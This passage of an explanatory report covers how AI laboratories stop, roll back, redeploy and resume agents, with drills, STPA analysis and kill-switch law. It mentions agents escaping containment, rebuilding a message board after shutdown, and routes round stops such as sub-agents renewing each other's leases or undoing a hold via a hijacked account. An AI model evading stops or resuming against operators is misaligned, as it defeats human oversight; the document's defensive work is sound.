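A stop can also cover too little, because it can miss agents that only read the suspect agent's output. In *AIRLOCK*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) gave a smart-home system a schedule with a bad entry and raised the alarm only after an assistant had read it. Blocking the schedule at its source still let 13 faulty lamp commands through. Blocking every device stopped them, but also stopped an unrelated program's commands. By tracing which agents had read the schedule, the researchers blocked all the faulty commands and kept the unrelated program's ten. Their method assumes that agents don't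 adapt to evade it, so responders facing a hostile agent should accept stopping more than they need to.

### Permissions that expire

Operators who have locked themselves out can't send a stop command, but if an agent's permission expires unless someone renews it, they can still stop the agent by not renewing it. OpenAI's Control Room uses a similar principle.

If a permission lasts for time T, the agent can continue for at most T after the last renewal. A short T limits the damage, but any fault in the renewal service that lasts longer than T also halts harmless agents.

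Sub-agents can stretch the limit. Suppose permissions last 60 seconds, and an agent can renew its sub-agents' permissions as long as its own is valid. Just before the top agent's permission runs out, it renews its sub-agent's for another 60 seconds. That sub-agent can later do the same for the one below. With d levels of agents:

longest delay = d × T

Four levels of agents could take four minutes to stop, but they all stop within 60 seconds if no permission can outlast the one above it. Reid and colleagues also recommend limiting how long each agent can run, so that sub-agents without a supervisor eventually shut down.

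Expired leases can make it hard to resume service. AWS uses leases to manage the physical servers that host its virtual machines, and its management software renews the leases regularly. A server without a lease can't accept new virtual machines, though the ones already on it keep running. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the leases depended on DynamoDB, a database service that became unreachable late on October 19, 2025. Over the next two and a half hours, leases began to expire.

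When the database returned at 2:25 a.m., the management software tried to restore all the leases at once. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before finishing, and each retry added to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 they began limiting new work and restarting the management software, which cleared the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28, three hours after the database returned.

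AWS hasn't published the numbers, but a service that can issue r permissions a second, each lasting T seconds, can never have more than r × T valid at once. At 100 a second and 60 seconds each, the limit is 6,000. If renewing a permission takes less work than issuing a new one, a laboratory could run 10,000 agents on this service for months and then be unable to restart them all after an outage. The agents would at least be stopped in the meantime, but operators who get their own permissions from the same service would have to wait in the same queue.

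### Rolling back to a version with a known hole

An old version of the software may have a security hole that engineers have since fixed, and an agent that can order a rollback can reopen it. This risk is easy to overlook because the old version has run before and so seems safe.

Phone makers have to guard against this. Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* describes an attacker who briefly gains control of a phone, installs an older version of Android with a known flaw, restarts the phone and uses the flaw to take it over permanently. The old version is genuine, so its signature (cryptographic proof of who published it) is valid. Rollback protection therefore adds a number to the check:

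1. The maker gives each version a rollback number, and raises the number when it fixes a security flaw.
2. The phone keeps the highest number it has accepted so far in storage that reveals tampering.
3. When the phone starts, it checks the signature and refuses to run a version whose number is lower than the stored one.

A version can have several such numbers, one for each part of the system. In an example from Google, a phone holds one copy of Android numbered 42 and 101 and another numbered 43 and 103. Once the phone has stored 43 and 103, it rejects the first copy.

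A rule against installing older versions can also stop an operator from returning to one for a legitimate reason. Suppose version 43 fixes a security hole in a laboratory's servers but crashes the monitoring program. The servers have stored the number 43, so they refuse version 42. Operators then have to keep running the faulty version or write and deploy a new one, which is slower than rolling back. They can reduce this risk by raising the stored number only after a new version has run well for a few days, but an attacker could still install the old, vulnerable version during those days.

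Android Open Source Project's *Device Integrity* lists rollback protection as a requirement, but the protection has no effect if the maker never raises the version number it checks. Copperhead's *verified boot* reports that makers have been reluctant to raise it for software that runs early in a phone's start-up, possibly because they want to test past releases, which the protection would prevent.

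The Update Framework, a widely used design for distributing software securely, offers a way around this conflict by numbering signed lists of files. In simplified form, a publisher signs a list of the files that computers may install and gives each new list a higher number. A computer rejects a list that has expired or has a lower number than the last one it accepted. If operators need to restore version 42 of the software, they sign a new list that includes it, say number 108. Computers that last accepted list 107 accept the new list and install the old version, but they reject list 95 if an attacker replays it, because its number is too low.

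An attacker who steals the signing key can turn this protection into a lockout by publishing a list with an enormous version number. Computers then reject every later list as a rollback, even one that contains the repair. The Update Framework calls this a fast-forward attack. To recover, the publisher replaces the keys, which makes computers delete the stored version numbers. An engineer who mistypes a version number could cause the same lockout.

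A faulty rollback check is easy to overlook because ordinary updates still work. Vulners' *CVE 2022 29173* describes such a fault in go-tuf, a program based on The Update Framework. Go-tuf compared new version numbers with zero instead of the last accepted number, so the check always passed.

The timing of the check also matters, since an accidental rollback caused the DynamoDB outage. Several AWS programs update the service's DNS addresses from a series of plans. One program confirmed that its plan was newer than the current one, but was unusually slow to apply it. Meanwhile, another program installed a much newer plan, which the slow program then overwrote with its outdated one. The other program's clean-up routine deleted the outdated plan, and with it every address for the service. This left the automation unable to install further plans until engineers repaired it by hand. A second check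 at the moment of installation would probably have prevented the outage.

For emergency rollbacks, a laboratory could keep its own signed list of approved versions. Security staff would remove a version when they found a serious security flaw in it. With one colleague's approval, responders could return to any version on the list within minutes. If the only working version had a known flaw, security staff could approve it for 12 hours on machines with no outside connection. Security staff would need a way to sign the list while the usual login service was down.

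Rolling back an agent's work is less reliable than rolling back software. According to the documentation that Li and colleagues examined, Claude Code can return code and conversations to an earlier checkpoint, but it doesn't undo changes made through shell commands or most changes made by sub-agents.

### Deploying during a freeze

A deployment can introduce anything, including a program that disables the stop command or an old version with a known security flaw. Anyone who can deploy freely can therefore get the other powers, so deployment needs the strictest conditions, such as approval by several people. It can also be slower, because if operators have already stopped the agent and everything it started, an extra hour of review mostly delays research.

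Companies often freeze deployments after an incident, because another change could make things worse or hide the cause. Similarly, after the DynamoDB outage, AWS switched off the faulty DNS automation worldwide until engineers could fix the flaw and add protections. This stopped only one piece of automation, so it didn't need to block the repair.

Suppose a laboratory freezes all releases after an agent escapes. The next day, an engineer finds that the monitoring program ignores one kind of network traffic and writes a three-line patch. The freeze blocks the patch too. The laboratory can either leave the gap open or lift the freeze and let through 200 unrelated changes finished in the meantime.

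A narrow emergency lane avoids this choice. It might work like this:

1. The person leading the response opens the lane for one fault in one component, for a few hours.
2. The engineer builds the patch from the version now running. The latest shared code would bring the 200 waiting changes with it.
3. The pipeline rejects the patch if it changes anything outside that component.
4. Two people who didn't write the patch approve it.
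5. The pipeline installs the patch on one machine, where engineers confirm that it fixes the fault and that the stop command still works. It then goes to the other machines in stages.

A model under suspicion should not write or review the patch. This may require changing the usual procedure, since an AI model screens every change in the generic laboratory that Carlucci and colleagues describe.

The urgent-patch lane has its own risks. Urgent patches can be faulty, and Cloudflare's December 2025 outage began during an urgent security fix. Engineers may also be tempted to call an ordinary change urgent if the lane is faster than normal review. Limiting the lane to one component and requiring a full review of every patch afterwards both make this harder.

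### Resuming

Conditions change while a system is paused, so resuming isn't simply the reverse of stopping. OpenAI (2026) described an outage on March 4, 2026, that began when a pause ended. A protective circuit breaker had paused some of the scheduling that assigns computing capacity to models, but other automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When scheduling resumed, the scheduler carried out all the queued changes at once.

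This took several inference engines out of service at once. Requests to many models were slow or failed for about 30 minutes, until engineers reassigned capacity by hand. OpenAI hasn't said why the circuit breaker paused scheduling or for how long.

A longer pause queues more changes, so the burst on resuming is larger. Suppose systems request q changes a minute, and each change takes a different engine out of service for s minutes. Normally, about q × s engines are out at any moment. After a pause of m minutes, carrying out the whole queue at once takes out q × m engines. At two changes a minute and five minutes per change, about 10 engines are out in normal operation and 480 after a four-hour pause.

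OpenAI said it would prevent large batches from running after long pauses and improve how its systems detect outdated information. Smaller batches spread the changes out, but the changes may still be wrong. It is safer to discard the queue and work out which changes are still needed.

Systems also have to resume in the right order. After the DynamoDB outage, AWS began launching virtual machines before their network settings had arrived. Some working equipment failed automatic health checks, so automated systems removed it from service, then restored it when the next check passed. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off the automatic response that was removing too much capacity and turned it back on only after virtual machines had recovered. They also took almost two and a half hours to lift the limits on requests.

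An agent may also resume with outdated instructions, such as an order to overwrite a file that someone has since corrected. Or it may repeat something it has already done. Khan found that in both versions of LangGraph, an interrupted step restarts from the beginning. If an agent makes a payment and then pauses for approval in the same step, it can pay again when it resumes.

The greater danger is that the original misbehavior returns. Zhan and colleagues note that newly started agents had built another message board within two days of OpenAI's first attempt to contain its agents in July 2026. Resuming therefore requires evidence that the cause is gone, and someone who isn't waiting for the work should judge that evidence.

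If resuming is too difficult, however, staff will hesitate to stop anything. Zhan and colleagues distinguish reversible holds, which pause a task or its output, from permanent revocations of permissions and credentials. The easy stop command should place a hold, which responders can release within minutes if the alarm is false. Releasing the hold should require a second person, because otherwise an agent that controls one responder's account could undo the stop.

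The times in this table are rough, and the longer ones assume that operators have already stopped the agent.

| Power | What misuse could do | How fast it must work | Authority it should need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Interrupt work or leave it half finished | Seconds to minutes | One person or a monitoring system, for a reversible hold |
| Roll back | Bring back a known security hole | Minutes | Two people, using a signed list of approved versions |
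| Deploy | Introduce anything, including ways around the other limits | An hour or more | Several people, for one fault in one component |
| Resume | Restart a harmful agent or apply outdated changes all at once | Minutes after a false alarm, otherwise no fixed limit | Two people, with evidence that the alarm was false or the cause is gone |

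## How to show that a recovery path works

A laboratory could set up separate routes for stopping, rolling back, deploying and resuming, and still find in an emergency that one of them no longer works. Staff rarely use these routes, so faults build up unnoticed. For example, the emergency credential might expire, or the engineer who knows how to use it might take another job. Someone might move the list of machine addresses to a new internal website that requires the login service the route was supposed to avoid.

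Regular tests make a large difference. Suppose something silently breaks a route once every two years on average, and each test finds the fault so that engineers can fix it at once. If λ is the number of breakages per year and T is the number of years between tests, the chance that the route is broken at a random moment is:

chance of a broken route = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

With λ = 0.5, this comes to 2% with monthly tests, 6% with quarterly tests and 21% with yearly ones. If nobody has tested the route for three years, the chance that it is broken is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%.

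Untested backups add much less safety than they seem to. Two independent paths that are each down 1% of the time are both down for about 53 minutes a year. If the second path is a backup that is tested once a year, and is therefore broken 21% of the time, both are down for more than 18 hours a year. A path that nobody has ever tested may never have worked, so it shouldn't count as a recovery path.

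### What each kind of test can find

The easiest method is to map the dependencies and use software to search the map for loops. Engineers can do this every day without risk to the running system. But the map contains only the dependencies that someone wrote down or software observed, so it will probably miss an emergency password stored behind the broken login service.

Deliberately breaking a component shows what depends on it. This is how Google discovered that losing its authentication servers locked staff out of their workstations. But engineers test only the failures they are willing to cause, and Facebook's drills before 2021 had never included the loss of its whole backbone. Engineers also tend to break one thing at a time, whereas responders to an AI incident may block a network and revoke credentials within the same hour. A short test can also end before open sessions and cached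 DNS answers expire, and so miss the lockout their expiry would cause.

Restoring from nothing means building a system on empty machines, using only the copies and instructions set aside for an emergency. This exposes dependencies that go unnoticed while the system is running. Render's DNS servers, for example, needed the control plane only when they started. A restore also shows whether backups are usable. It provides little evidence about whether staff can stop an agent that is already running. A trial on 50 machines also may not reveal the queues that form when 5,000 restart together.

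In a timed drill, someone switches off the normal route, starts a clock and asks the staff on call to stop a harmless test job or restore an earlier version. This is the only one of the four methods that also tests the people. An announced drill can make the staff look better prepared than they are, because the key-holders will be awake and have their keys with them. It is better to hold drills without warning, sometimes at night, and to begin only after all open sessions have expired. The drill could cause a real lockout, so someone who isn't taking part should keep a working route in reserve.

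Even a perfect record of drills proves less than it seems to. If a route has worked in n independent drills out of n, the highest failure rate still compatible with that record at the usual 95% confidence level is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Drills are much more useful for finding faults than for proving reliability. After ten successful drills in a row, a recovery route could still fail up to 26% of the time, at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time would take 299 successes in a row, and no laboratory will run that many drills on a route before it changes. But a single failed drill reveals a fault that engineers can fix the same day.

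### Meta's tools for a broken control plane

*(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which one of Meta's data centers locked engineers out, even though Meta had a dependency map and recovery tools. Meta runs its programs in containers, each of which packages a program with the files it needs. In each cluster, a scheduler starts and stops the containers. The scheduler also runs in a container, so separate, higher-level schedulers manage it.

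One of the data stores that Meta's control plane relied on was running under the ordinary cluster scheduler instead of a higher-level one. Meta had software to detect this kind of mistake, but this one got through. Then a faulty new version of the cluster scheduler began stopping jobs that should have kept running. When it stopped the data store, the scheduler went down too. Engineers couldn't revert the change the normal way because that required the scheduler.

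They used Belljar, a set of tools that can start containers without a working scheduler:

1. They found the machines that had been running the scheduler and installed the right version of its program.
2. They started it in a "recovery container", with settings that turned off the faulty code.
3. The scheduler took control of the cluster again and restarted the jobs it had stopped.
4. The engineers reverted the faulty change in the normal way and shut down the recovery container.

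Meta releases changes in stages, so the fault had reached only one data center. Engineers sent that center's traffic elsewhere, and most users noticed only a short outage. Meta later moved the data store under a higher-level scheduler.

Automated checks keep testing Belljar, but large outages are so rare that engineers hardly ever use it. Lopreiato and colleagues worry that people will handle an unfamiliar tool badly under stress, so Meta makes its teams regularly practice recovery scenarios with it.

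The incident is good evidence that a tool below the control plane can break a circular dependency. It is weaker evidence about recovery speed, since Meta's engineers give no times. It also involved neither an AI system nor a safety control. At an AI laboratory, a tool like Belljar would add a risk, because an agent with access to it could start programs without going through the scheduler. The laboratory would have to guard it as carefully as any other break-glass access.

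### Cloudflare's drill

Cloudflare's emergency routes were much less developed during its two outages in late 2025. In its plan that December, it promised to give the right people emergency access by the end of March 2026 and to hold training exercises more often.

Cloudflare began by auditing the tools that staff need to see what systems are doing, find faults and make changes. It then built backup ways of authorizing staff for 18 key services, with emergency scripts and proxies to support them. Small teams practiced first, and on April 7, 2026, more than 200 people took part in an engineering-wide drill. Cloudflare says automation keeps the backup routes working and drills give engineers the "muscle memory" to use them.

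Cloudflare hasn't named the 18 services or said what it learned from the drills. The 200 people using new emergency routes for the first time probably ran into at least one problem, and those problems would be the most useful details for anyone who wants to copy the program. Cloudflare also hasn't said how many people got in or how long they took, so we know that it has practiced but not how quickly it could recover. It may have decided that such details would help attackers.

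The rebuild opened the emergency routes to more people, which lowers the chance that nobody can get in but gives an intruder more accounts to steal. This is probably the right choice for Cloudflare, whose engineers had just been locked out twice. A laboratory that is containing a capable agent might prefer to train 200 people and give each access to only a few tools.

To avoid repeating old mistakes, Cloudflare also collected the lessons of its outages in a set of mandatory rules called the Codex. AI reviewers check every code change against these rules and require extra human review for any that seem to break them. This may catch a new circular dependency before release, but only if a rule covers it.

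### Looking for lockouts nobody has thought of

A drill tests a failure that someone has already imagined. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, is a systematic way to imagine more of them. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. An analyst goes through four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid, the hazards (states of the system that could lead to them) and the constraints that would prevent each hazard.
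2. Draw the control structure, with commands going down from each controller and feedback coming back up.
3. For each command, ask when it would be dangerous to give it, not to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to end it too soon or too late.
4. Work out how each of these could come about, and how a correct command could fail to take effect.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to their generic laboratory, where an AI coding agent can change the company's own code. Their control structure has a safety and security team at the top, followed by the software engineers, the agent, and the code. Both the safety team and the engineers can shut down a running copy of the agent.

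One of the eight hazards they list is that the deployment architecture "creates dependencies that prevent safe rollback or shutdown", which is close to a definition of self-lockout. They derive three constraints from it. The laboratory must not create such dependencies. If one appears, the laboratory must detect it and restore rollback and shutdown before the agent does any more safety-relevant work. If the agent has already caused losses, the laboratory must isolate it some other way, for example by cutting its network or revoking its credentials.

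Under the second constraint, a laboratory that discovers its rollback no longer works would have to pause the agent's sensitive work until engineers had repaired the rollback, even if the stop command still worked and the agent had done nothing wrong. The pause would be expensive, but the rule gives the laboratory a strong reason to keep rollback working.

The researchers used one language model to generate about 250 ways things could go wrong and another to group them into 35 types. Several types involve failures to halt the agent. The connection that carries the command may be broken, or another process may hold a lock that blocks it. The shutdown may rely on the agent's own program to cooperate. The agent may have moved to a different machine, so the command goes to the wrong place. An engineer may also remove a permission while the agent still holds a credential stored before the change.

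Reversing the agent's changes is harder and takes more than restoring the earlier code, because automated systems may have picked up a bad change before the agent was stopped. Carlucci and colleagues propose that the laboratory trace everything that used the change, including services already running on it, and return all of it to a safe state. They also warn that a correction can introduce new faults.

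They also used two related methods. One, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), looks for gaps in a plan before anyone has built the system. They applied it to laboratories' published safety frameworks and to current law, and found that these documents mention a power to pause, restrict or reroute a model but don't specify who holds it. The documents do name an executive who can approve an early internal deployment. Someone may well hold the power to pause in practice, but an outsider can't check whether anyone does.

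The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a method for examining how ordinary work can weaken a system even when nothing breaks. In one pattern, exceptions to permissions accumulate while staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Staff might likewise delete an emergency login that looks unnecessary because nobody has used it for two years.

These findings come only from public documents. Carlucci and colleagues present them as possibilities for a developer to check and don't rank them by likelihood. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to defeat the controls, which seriously limits its use when the concern is a hostile agent.

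### One control loop, worked through

In the earlier example, a responder blocks all outbound traffic from a research network whose login service relies on an outside identity provider. The responder is the controller, the block is the command, the network is what the command controls, and the firewall's traffic log is the feedback. The hazard is that nobody can lift the block.

| When the command is unsafe | What happens |
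|---|---|
| The responder doesn't give it | The agent keeps sending data out |
| The responder gives it | The login service loses its identity provider, so nobody new can log in to the firewall |
| The responder gives it too late or in the wrong order | The data has already left, or the block starts before anyone has exempted the identity provider |
| The block ends too soon or lasts too long | The agent starts sending again, or the last open session expires and nobody can lift the block |

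The fourth step is to work out how the lockout could happen. The responder may have had accurate information and followed a written procedure to block everything, or may have been misled because their own session still works and the firewall's console looks normal. Later, the order to lift the block may fail because the firewall can't check the login of the person giving it. Or the firewall may accept the order and then restart from a saved configuration that still contains the block.

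Each explanation implies a different repair. The procedure should exempt the identity provider. The console should show whether a new login would succeed, because a session can stay open even when new logins fail. The firewall needs an emergency account that it can verify locally, and lifting a block should also remove it from the saved configuration.

To run the drill, staff should impose the block on a test network, wait until every session has expired, and then ask someone who wasn't logged in to lift it. If sessions last eight hours, a ten-minute drill will succeed every time and miss the lockout.

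### What a laboratory could report

Three measures would tell an outsider most of what they need to know about a laboratory's ability to recover.

The first measure is how long it takes to stop the agent after the decision to do so. The clock should run until the last program that the agent started has ended, because some tools report success while a program is still running. OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds for Control Room covers only the model's output. The laboratory should also report the time from alert to decision, which can be far longer. In July 2026, OpenAI's responders began stopping the hacking evaluation more than five and a half hours after the alert. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that auditors look at the whole interval from alert to intervention.

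A median recovery time can hide a serious delay. If nine drills take two minutes each and the tenth takes five hours, the median is still two minutes. A laboratory should therefore also publish its slowest time and the share of drills that met its time limit.

The second measure is the time to restore, which should run until a known good version is working and operators can again observe, stop, roll back and deploy. Measuring this could encourage laboratories to restart too early. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that lifting containment before removing the threat recreates the earlier conditions, which is roughly what happened when OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7. If the same problem returns after a restart, the laboratory should treat it as one incident and continue counting the time to restore.

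The third is the share of recovery paths exercised in the last quarter. To calculate it, the laboratory needs a list of paths, and a sensible list pairs each power with each containment measure. Four powers (observing, stopping, rolling back and deploying) and five measures give 20 pairs. If staff exercise 12 of them and nine work within the time limit, the laboratory has exercised 60% of its paths and shown that 45% work. It should report both figures and the length of the list, since deleting a difficult path would otherwise improve the score.

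Exact figures could also show an attacker, or an agent that reads them, where the gaps are. For operational data of this kind, Carlucci and colleagues recommend publishing summaries and giving the details to an auditor in confidence. This seems a good compromise if the auditor can watch a drill rather than only read about it.

### What the law requires

Laws on stopping AI mostly call for an ability to stop it. They contain very little about restoring a system or about proving that stopping or restoring works. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines 40 laws, standards and company frameworks that govern AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and none sets out when operation may resume.

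The best-known requirement is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, under which the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state. The company that provides the system must build in this ability. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. These rules cover a laboratory's internal research agent only if the agent counts as high-risk.

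Recovery is optional under the Act. Under Article 15, companies may make a system robust through redundancy, which may include backup plans. Before putting a system on the market, the provider must assess its oversight measures in technical documents. These documents can show that the provider designed a stop button, but not that the button still works two years later on a customer's network. Perez also notes that the Act's chain of notifications doesn't require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running.

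A single stop button may not be enough. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control these places, and stopping the agent at one can leave work running at another. No law in the survey provides for stopping an agent at several places at once.

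Some evidence suggests that the ability to stop an AI system is often missing. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. In 35 incidents with highly autonomous systems, a stop would have been possible in principle but wasn't available. In 30 of these, the missing element was technical, not legal. But only six of the 30 involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles or robots, so the result is weak evidence about AI laboratories.

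The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would go further. It covers systems that took more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. After certain serious incidents, the department could order a company to take these steps.

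On restoration, the bill only requires the department to consider, when it writes its rules, whether companies must be able to move work to a backup or an earlier version, but the department could decide not to require this.

After an emergency order, the bill requires the company to confirm that it has carried out the order and the department to verify this, for example by inspecting the site. The bill doesn't require a drill beforehand, so a company could maintain a shutdown system for years and discover that it doesn't work on the day the government orders a shutdown.

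One clause in the bill could discourage testing. A breach caused by a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This sensibly gives a company time to fix a fault it finds in a drill without a penalty. But the 30 days begin only at discovery, so they never begin for a company that never tests its shutdown system. Read literally, the clause would also excuse a company that couldn't carry out an emergency order because of such a defect.

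The bill also excludes structured testing from the incidents it covers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. An internal lockout in which the AI did nothing unusual might not count either, unless "interference with" a lawful shutdown instruction includes the company's own firewall blocking it.

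In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Ted Lieu, the Democrat who introduced it with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended. In September, the Senate had blocked John Kennedy's request for unanimous consent to advance a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

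In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages by July 1, after the company trained a filter against the weakness that worried the government. Perez describes this as a structured reopening based on evidence, which current law almost entirely neglects. Because no rule covered restoration, the government and the company had to work out the conditions as they went.

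Company rules sometimes require more than the law does. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard requires its developers to describe how they would roll back a system or turn off features, and how long each change would take to reach every place the system runs. This is close to measuring recovery time, but developers can meet the requirement with an estimate.

Perez proposes that emergency orders state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that a company has met them. Perez would also have institutions keep offline copies of essential records and test that they can restore them. The companies that control each stopping point would have to maintain the ability to stop there and agree on a plan before deployment.

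Requiring drills by law would be a natural addition. The main objection is that companies would practice the easiest case every quarter and file the certificate. An auditor could prevent much of this by choosing which containment measure to test and when, and by asking for a rollback as well as a stop. If the AI Kill Switch Act passed, the department could recommend such drills in the voluntary standards it would have to publish within 180 days, but it would need a binding rule to require them.
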